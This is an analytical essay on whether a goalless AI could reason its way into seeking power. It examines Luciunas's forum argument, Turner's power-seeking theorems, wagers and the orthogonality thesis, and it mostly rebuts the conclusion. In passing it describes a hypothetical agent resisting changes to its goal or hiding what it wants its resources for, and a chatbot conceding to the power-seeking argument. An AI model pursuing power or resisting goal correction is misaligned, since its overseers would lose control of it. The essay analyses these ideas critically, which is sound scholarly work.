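Engineers first train a language model to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training lowers the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 1.39 to about 0.69. The formula has no term for the purpose of the text.

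In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that models trained to predict the next token have no substantive goals. He doesn't count prediction as a goal, because a prediction doesn't influence what comes next. He thinks an intelligent system has to try to bring something about in the world, and that it learns from reward whether it has succeeded.

This is right about predictive training, where the model can't affect the text it learns from. Patel later replied that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because a model that has learned to imitate people is a good starting point for learning from rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly compared predictive training to a crude version of evolution, which gives animals a great deal before they learn anything themselves. Both replies leave open whether prediction alone can produce goals.

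Jacob Andreas's "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022) gives a more direct reason to think that a process without goals can produce an agent that has them. People write for purposes and about people who have purposes, so a model that predicts their text well has to keep track of those purposes. To complete "She was thirsty, so she went to the kitchen for a glass of", it helps to know what thirsty people want. Andreas argued that models can infer the beliefs and goals of the supposed writer, and that these inferences then shape the text the models produce.

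When the model generates text, its output does influence what comes next. Suppose someone gives it the record of a chess game between two masters and lets it continue. If it has learned enough about chess, it will choose moves that tend to win, and if its opponent plays something unexpected, it will adjust its plan. If the record shows a player who is trying to lose, the same model may try to lose. While the game lasts, the model's behaviour is more like pursuing a goal than following a habit, because one piece of information about what the player wants changes all the moves.

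Predictive training, then, may produce an ability to pursue many goals without a lasting preference for any of them. Later training with rewards can make some of those goals more persistent. Goals were also involved from the start, because engineers chose the loss and the text came from billions of people with their own needs and goals.

Claims that language models can do without goals also usually rely on some kind of preference. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of "goal-free" agents that receive no external rewards, and compares them to the Taoist ideal of effortless action. Curiosity drives these agents, so they prefer new experiences to familiar ones.

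A model that has only been trained to predict text may be closer to starting without goals. If someone asks what it wants, it will give the answer that the person it seems to be writing as would probably give. Changing a few words at the beginning of the text may give it a different goal.

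## Whether a reasoner without a goal could argue itself into one

All the ways of acquiring a goal described so far need something besides reasoning, such as natural selection, a body with needs or a large stock of human writing. Donatas Luciunas, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks reasoning is enough. He has argued in a series of posts that an intelligent system with no known goal would conclude that it ought to seek power. An archived copy of one of them, "Orthogonality Thesis is wrong", dates from 17 March 2023.

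### Preparing for any goal

Pieced together from his posts and his replies to readers, the system's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. I don't know of any goal that I have.
2. Not knowing of a goal is different from knowing that there isn't one, so I may have one, now or later.
3. Whatever the goal turns out to be, power (resources and options) would probably help me to achieve it.
4. So I ought to prepare for any goal by seeking power.

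Luciunas supports premise 2 by comparison with people who feel well but still go for health checks, because not knowing of an illness doesn't prove that they are healthy. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* he adds a parable about a crowd choosing between five alternatives. A Christian, a Muslim and a humanist each recommend a different one, an existentialist tells everyone to choose for themselves, and a nihilist proposes drawing lots. Then an ordinary man points out that they may learn later which alternative is best, so they should choose whichever leaves them most freedom to change their minds.

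That is sensible advice for the crowd, who already want to choose the best alternative. It is also sensible for a system that has a goal but can't read it, though such a system started with a goal. If nothing matters to a system yet, premise 2 gives it only the possibility that something will matter later.

A reader objected that Luciunas assumed the agent should care about what it might care about in future, and that this is already an "ought". Luciunas replied that he hadn't assumed it. In *Alignment is not intelligent* he grants that caring about future preferences is "goal like", but says it arises from uncertainty about the future, which nobody can deny.

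The uncertainty is real, but premises 1 to 3 are all factual, and the conclusion is an "ought" that could be false if the norms were different. By Russell's theorem, the conclusion doesn't follow from those premises. The argument needs another premise, such as "I ought to do what would serve the goals I may come to have", and uncertainty about the future isn't evidence for that premise.

Luciunas could drop the word "ought" and claim only that any intelligent system would in fact prepare. One reader came close to supporting him by saying that a goalless agent wouldn't do anything, and that an agent trying to find out whether it has a goal already has one. Another replied that not everything that happens is caused by a goal. A system with no goal might twitch, sit still or calculate the digits of pi. Luciunas thought his critics were assuming that an agent does nothing until it gets a goal,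 whereas he assumed only that it does nothing if it is certain never to get one. But a reader pointed out that a claim about every possible agent can't rely on either assumption.

### Three outcomes and a weight

Suppose a system can bring about one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and will later acquire a goal that favours one of them. It has no idea which, so each has a 1/3 probability of being favoured. The system can commit to A now or wait until it has the goal.

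If it commits now, it has a 1/3 chance of satisfying the later goal. If it waits, it can choose whichever outcome the goal favours, so its chance is 1. Let w be the weight that the system now gives to satisfying the later goal. The advantage of waiting is

w × (1 − 1/3) = w × 2/3.

If w is 1, waiting is better by about 0.67. If w is 0, waiting is neither better nor worse, so the system has no reason to prefer it. If w is −1, waiting is worse by about 0.67, and the system should commit to A to reduce the chance that its later self gets what it wants.

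A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* gave examples that fit two of these cases. Someone who hates chocolate but knows they will love it tomorrow might buy some today because their goal of enjoying things stays the same, so w is positive. A kind person with a 1% chance of turning into a violent psychopath because of a genetic disorder wouldn't make notes on where potential victims live in case the information became useful. They might deliberately avoid collecting it and warn people to be suspicious of them, so w is negative.

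The 1/3 in the calculation comes from the system's ignorance, but w doesn't. A system could also be ignorant about what w ought to be. If it thought +1 and −1 were equally likely to be right, the average would be 0, and that average would affect what it does only if it cared about getting w right.

The calculation also assumes, in Luciunas's favour, that nothing is lost by waiting and that the later goal is only about which outcome occurs. One of his readers suggested goals such as doing minimal harm or using minimal resources. A system that had spent years accumulating power would already have done badly at using minimal resources.

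Waiting is useful only if the system eventually makes a choice, so the calculation can't support Luciunas's further claim that intelligent agents would seek power endlessly. Gerardus Mercator, another forum user, showed this for an agent that wants paperclips. Let the value of a strategy S be

u(S) = ∫ E[paperclips existing at time t | S] dt,

from now into the indefinite future. An agent that spends all its effort on protecting itself makes no paperclips and scores 0. An agent that first makes one paperclip, then protects itself, scores p × x, where p is its chance of making the paperclip and x is how long the paperclip is likely to last. With p at 0.9 and x at 100 years, that comes to 90 paperclip-years. The second strategy may be slightly more dangerous, but survival counts in the formula only if it leads to paperclips.

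### Cups before paperclips

Luciunas also has an argument about agents that do have a goal. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an agent's final goal is to produce cups, but it knows that on New Year's Eve the goal will change to producing paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. Luciunas thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory now, because it knows it will want paperclips.

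If the agent evaluates its options by counting cups, starting the factory makes no difference, so w is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. Austin Long tests this by supposing that building the factory would mean even a few fewer cups. The agent then won't build it until its goal has changed, and it would make that change less likely if it could, because an agent that wants paperclips will produce fewer cups. Luciunas's version leaves out every action that would conflict with the current goal, which makes starting the factory look more reasonable than it is.

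Another reader suggested describing the agent with one unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, then paperclips". Such an agent should start the factory early enough to have it ready in time for 2025. But this agent differs from the one that only wants cups, even though both may produce the same number of cups in December.

Long also argues that an agent that can't predict its new goal has no reason to build the factory, because the new goal could just as easily be to minimise the number of paperclips. This is a good objection to building a factory but a weaker objection to keeping options open, because an agent with money in the bank could later build a paperclip factory or buy one and close it.

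Luciunas's better example is a traveller who finds a mysterious object and packs it because it might turn out to be useful. He sees no reason why this reasoning should apply only to means and not to final goals. Mercator accepts that an agent should look out for new things that would help it, but points out that the reason for doing so is to achieve the final goal, so letting that goal change would defeat the purpose. An unknown object might be worth carrying because the traveller has somewhere to go, or at least wants to eat and stay warm.

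### Theorems about power

The mathematics behind premise 3 is much stronger than the rest of the argument. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues proved that for many reward functions, the best policy keeps options open.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, and the right door leads to a choice between B and C. The outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. A has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent should go left in those two and right in the other four.

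The general result covers environments with a similar symmetry, in which one action leads to options that include a copy of everything the other action leads to. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions, and at least as many of them favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state s as

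POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the value that the best policy can achieve from s, R(s) is the reward at s itself, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If the agent remains at the outcome it chooses, and each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the power of the left-hand room is the average reward of A, which is 1/2. The power of the right-hand room is the average of the larger of two such rewards, which is 2/3.

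This resembles the three-outcome calculation without w, because Turner and colleagues consider agents that act optimally for their own reward function. If all three outcomes have a reward of 2, shuffling the rewards changes nothing and both doors are equally good. The theorem therefore gives an indifferent system no reason to choose the right-hand door. Mathematicians can average over reward functions an agent might have had, but the agent need not do so or care about the result.

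Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents to decision-making processes that are easy to redirect. Changing a few entries in a robot's memory will make it carry a vase to a different place, whereas no small change to a ball will make it roll to a different valley. A robot whose goal nobody has set is easy to redirect in this sense. Most targets would lead it to seek power, but that doesn't make it do so before someone gives it a target.

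Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the usual worry about power-seeking AI in similar terms: many kinds of agents will pursue power because they will find it useful for their goals. This explanation assumes the agents already have goals.

Even those agents' behaviour can be hard to predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction because we can't always rank an agent's options by power. Suppose one door leads to A or B and another leads to B or C. Neither gives the agent more options, and which door is better depends on whether its goal is more likely to favour A or C. The rule "prepare for any goal" doesn't help the agent choose between the doors unless the agent has some idea of which goals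 it might acquire.

### If there is a goal for everyone

Luciunas has also argued that there might be an objective goal that every rational being ought to pursue, whether or not it wants to. In *God vs AI scientifically* he calls this a "fundamental ought" and compares following it with following the goal the agent was given. If a fundamental "ought" exists, following it is better. If it doesn't, he thinks there is no scale on which to measure either action, so he enters an empty-set symbol instead of a number. He concludes that the agent should always look for the fundamental "ought", and should seek power to find it.

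One reader objected that an expected value needs a number in every case, so if the value in one case is undefined, the total for both actions is undefined too. Another argued that if engineers define an AI's goal as whatever is written in a letter on top of Mount Everest, the AI has every reason to go and read the letter. But if the AI only thinks there is some chance that such a letter exists, and has another goal in the meantime, most of what it cares about may still depend on that other goal.

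In *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, Luciunas argues that nobody can rule out an outcome with infinite utility, and that even a tiny chance of one outweighs everything finite. But if an action has some chance of infinitely good results and some chance of infinitely bad ones, its expected utility is undefined, however unlikely the bad results are. And no outcome has infinite utility for a system that ranks all outcomes equal. *AGI is impossible to control*, a post on a European Commission website, argues similarly that there may be threats the system doesn't know about, so it must find and eliminate them. A commenter calls the last step a non sequitur, and the word "threat" already implies that the system has something to lose.

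Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, had a similar idea in the late 1990s. He thought that if life has no meaning, we lose nothing by acting as though it had one. If it does have a meaning, a superintelligence would be better than we are at discovering it. Creating a superintelligence could therefore be an interim goal until we knew the real one.

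By 2008 Yudkowsky had rejected this way of thinking. In "No Universally Compelling Arguments" he pointed out that a mind is a physical system, and that for any system that accepts an argument, we can describe another that doesn't. A commenter on *God vs AI scientifically* objected that this is trivial if the systems include stones and clouds of gas. The commenter was more interested in whether an argument could persuade every rational mind, even if those minds shared no assumptions. Yudkowsky's point doesn't fully answer that question, because someone can always say that the unpersuaded system wasn't rational.

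### Ross's wager

The philosopher Jacob Ross worked out the idea behind the interim goal much more carefully in "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006). He asked what we should do if we think that probably nothing matters. Suppose that someone gives a probability of 0.99 to a theory on which all options are equally good, and 0.01 to a theory on which docking is worth 10 and staying put is worth 4. If k is the value that the first theory gives to every option, then

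- docking has an expected value of 0.99k + 0.01 × 10 = 0.99k + 0.10
- staying has an expected value of 0.99k + 0.01 × 4 = 0.99k + 0.04.

The difference is 0.06 in favour of docking, whatever k is. The first theory cancels out, so this person can ignore it when deciding what to do.

Strict nihilism assigns no values, not even equal ones, which leads to the same difficulty as Luciunas's empty-set symbol. Ross can avoid the sum by arguing that nihilism provides no reason for or against anything, so it can't outweigh the reasons we might have if it is false.

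Joe Carlsmith criticised wagers of this kind in "Against the normative realist's wager" (2022). He imagined a deal that gives you a modest prize if there are objective values and has horrible consequences for you and your family if there aren't. According to the wager, you should ignore what happens if there are no objective values, so you should accept the deal. Almost nobody would, and refusing doesn't seem to be a mistake. People care about their families, and few would stop caring if they became convinced that no objective fact required it.

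This objection is convincing when the person making the wager already cares about something. The indifferent system doesn't, so it loses nothing by the horrible half of the deal, but the wager still gives it no motive to dock. The 0.06 is a difference between what two actions are worth according to a theory, and it can motivate the system only if the system cares about doing what it may have reason to do. Most of the people Ross was writing for do care about that, but the indifferent system doesn't, so the weight w is still missing.

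The wager also needs one theory to be more probable than its opposite. If the system assigns a probability of 0.01 to a theory on which docking is better by 6, and 0.01 to a theory on which staying is better by 6, the two cancel out. Luciunas accepts that an opposite wager can refute a wager, but he thinks that seeking power is what remains after weighing all the wagers. A reader replied that more power is better only if everything else is equal, and that what remains is whatever goals and options the agent had before it considered any wagers. A system that had no goals to begin with would therefore still have none.

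### Aims that come with being an agent

Luciunas often says that an agent which ignores goals it may have later isn't really intelligent. If "intelligent" includes caring about such goals, his conclusion is true by definition, but it doesn't apply to a system that is very good at solving problems and doesn't care about them. Constitutivists defend a more careful version of this argument, in which acting for reasons, by its nature, commits an agent to certain aims.

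David Velleman argues that aiming at truth is part of what belief is, because a state that had no tendency to fit the evidence wouldn't be a belief. He thinks action similarly aims at self-understanding. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why and stops until the reason comes back. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to know what they are doing and tend to do what would make sense to them.

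Christine Korsgaard draws a larger conclusion in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She thinks actions come with a built-in standard, as houses do. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and in her view an action has to come from the whole person, not just from whichever desire is strongest. People make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles, which she argues commits them to taking the means to their ends, and ultimately to morality.

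David Enoch replied in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that even if nobody counts as an agent without aiming at self-understanding or unity, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks that aim. He compares this with chess. Even if playing chess requires aiming at checkmate, a person who moves the pieces for fun can ask why they should play chess at all. Constitutivists would have to give a reason for being an agent that doesn't come from the rules of agency.

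Velleman and Luca Ferrero answered that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. No one can ask for a reason to be an agent from outside agency, because asking is already deliberating, which is what agents do. In "Shmagency Revisited" (2011), Enoch replied that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give us a reason to do it well. For example, a person forced to play chess forever might still not care about winning.

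Enoch seems right that an inescapable aim isn't automatically a good one, so the constitutivists haven't clearly derived an "ought" from the nature of agency. But if their account of agents is correct, an agent has the aim whether or not it has a reason to, and having the aim is enough to motivate it.

But this doesn't help a system that starts with no goal. If every agent has certain aims, then a system to which nothing matters isn't yet an agent in the constitutivists' sense, and could be a shmagent. Their theory describes the aims it would have as an agent, but doesn't give it a way to become one or a reason to try.

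One might say that reasoning alone makes the system an agent. In *Alignment is not intelligent*, which reproduces a conversation between Luciunas and the chatbot Claude, Claude suggests an intelligence that computes but doesn't act, then notes that such a system would still have to choose what to compute. Luciunas agrees and says that computing is acting. Claude eventually accepts his whole argument, but chatbots are often easy to persuade. Mercator accepts that we can probably interpret anything intelligent as having some goal, but doesn't see why it would follow that it seeks as much power as possible.

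Mercator's reply seems right. A program that calculates the digits of pi follows a fixed rule about what to compute next and doesn't need to prefer one digit to another. A system that really wanted to know whether it had a goal might well want more computing power, but it would have started with curiosity. The universal aims that constitutivists propose don't obviously lead to power either. Velleman's agent does what makes sense in light of its desires, habits and past, and a system with none of these would have little to make sense of. Paul Katsafanas comes closest. He follows Nietzsche in arguing that all action aims partly at meeting and overcoming resistance, but he bases this on a theory of human drives.

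### What the orthogonality thesis does and doesn't claim

Luciunas presents all this as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One reader of *Alignment is not intelligent* noticed that the thesis doesn't cover minds without goals. A reply to *Orthogonality thesis burden of proof* adds that a tendency to seek power would be compatible with the thesis, which concerns the goals an agent can have, not the behaviour they lead to. Two agents could both collect money and computers, one to make paperclips and the other to do medical research. To refute the thesis, Luciunas needs his stronger claim that an intelligent agent would abandon paperclips after thinking about it.

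The weak form of the thesis is that such agents are possible. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions, since a mind too simple to understand a goal can't pursue it, and an agent whose strongest desire was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The strong form holds that creating an intelligent agent with a certain goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. Defenders imagine aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They argue that if a mind can work out what would produce the most paperclips, someone could build a mind that does this and acts on the answer without being paid.

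Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower thesis in three steps. He argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, second that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and third that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that discussions of the thesis, including Armstrong's, move from the claim that clever agents with strange goals are possible to the stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. Height matters in basketball even though at least one professional player was 160 centimetres tall. If we know only that clever agents with strange goals are possible, we don't yet know how likely we are to build them.

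Some philosophers doubt even the weak form, because they think a fully rational agent would see which goals are worth having. Bostrom borrowed an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. A critic can say that a fully rational person would start to care about Tuesdays. But even if the man isn't rational in this demanding sense, he could still be excellent at planning, and an AI system with odd goals would need only that ability to be dangerous.

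Leonard Dung makes a related defence in "Is superintelligence necessarily moral?" (2024). He considers the argument that intelligence includes the ability to reason about morality, and replies that a system can have this ability without basing its goals on it, much as a historian can explain a code of honour without following it. He also considers an argument from moral internalism, the view that people who sincerely judge an action to be right are at least somewhat motivated to do it. According to this argument, if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would discover them, it would have to be motivated by them. Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which links motivation to moral judgements but doesn't guarantee that every intelligent system makes them. A system could predict perfectly what people call right without making any moral judgements of its own. A defender of the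 argument might say that such a system is missing a truth, but it could have all the information we use to recognise right actions and lack only the kind of judgement that motivates us.

### Building an agent that chooses its values

Michele Campolo, another writer on AI alignment, has proposed trying to build agents of the kind that Luciunas thinks must arise. Campolo's "free agents" would form and revise their values by reasoning, rather than pursue a fixed goal set by their designers. People do something similar when they come to think that a practice they grew up with is wrong. Campolo hopes that such an agent could arrive at good values even if its designers didn't know how to specify them.

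This doesn't contradict the weak orthogonality thesis, because one possible agent could reason its way to good values while many others don't. Campolo says the central claim was only that one such aligned agent could exist. Campolo adds that the description is still far from an algorithm and that agents of this kind aren't all guaranteed to be aligned.

A free agent would not have to begin with nothing, either. To revise its values, it must treat some considerations as reasons for changing them, and its designers have to choose those considerations or build a process that does. Suppose one free agent treats the fact that an action causes pain as a reason against it, while another treats the same fact as information about nerves. Both could reason without mistakes and never agree, however long they continued. People are in a better position because they start with pains, affections and a habit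 of justifying themselves to each other, and moral arguments can appeal to all of these. The possibility of permanent disagreement is an objection to the idea that free agents would converge from any starting point. It is hardly an objection to building them, since designers could give a machine a starting point similar to ours.

### Which goals last

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* avoids these difficulties because its claim that competition favours goals pursued through intelligence doesn't rely on what reasoning can prove. According to the post, if intelligent agents tend to converge on any goal, it is "intelligence optimization itself" rather than human morality or paperclips. The post adds that this would not guarantee compatibility with human beings.

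This is plausible as a claim about which goals are likely, and it fits how selection affects reward functions. But one commenter argued that it doesn't count against even the strong orthogonality thesis, which is about how hard it would be to build a mind with a given goal if it had no competitors. Nobody sensible believes that every goal is equally likely to survive competition.

The advantage might also be smaller than it looks. An agent that wants paperclips and understands its rivals would also improve its intelligence and keep its options open, so that it could make more paperclips later. It would fall behind only by the resources it used on paperclips during the competition, and a patient agent might use almost none until it had won. Selection would then favour patience and caution more than any particular final goal. But if the competition never ended, the agent might never make the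 paperclips, and an observer might have no way to tell what it wanted its resources for.

An indifferent reasoner could accept every step of this argument and correctly conclude that systems which seek power tend to outlast those that don't. It would then know something about which systems will be around in a thousand years, but it wouldn't care whether it was one of them.
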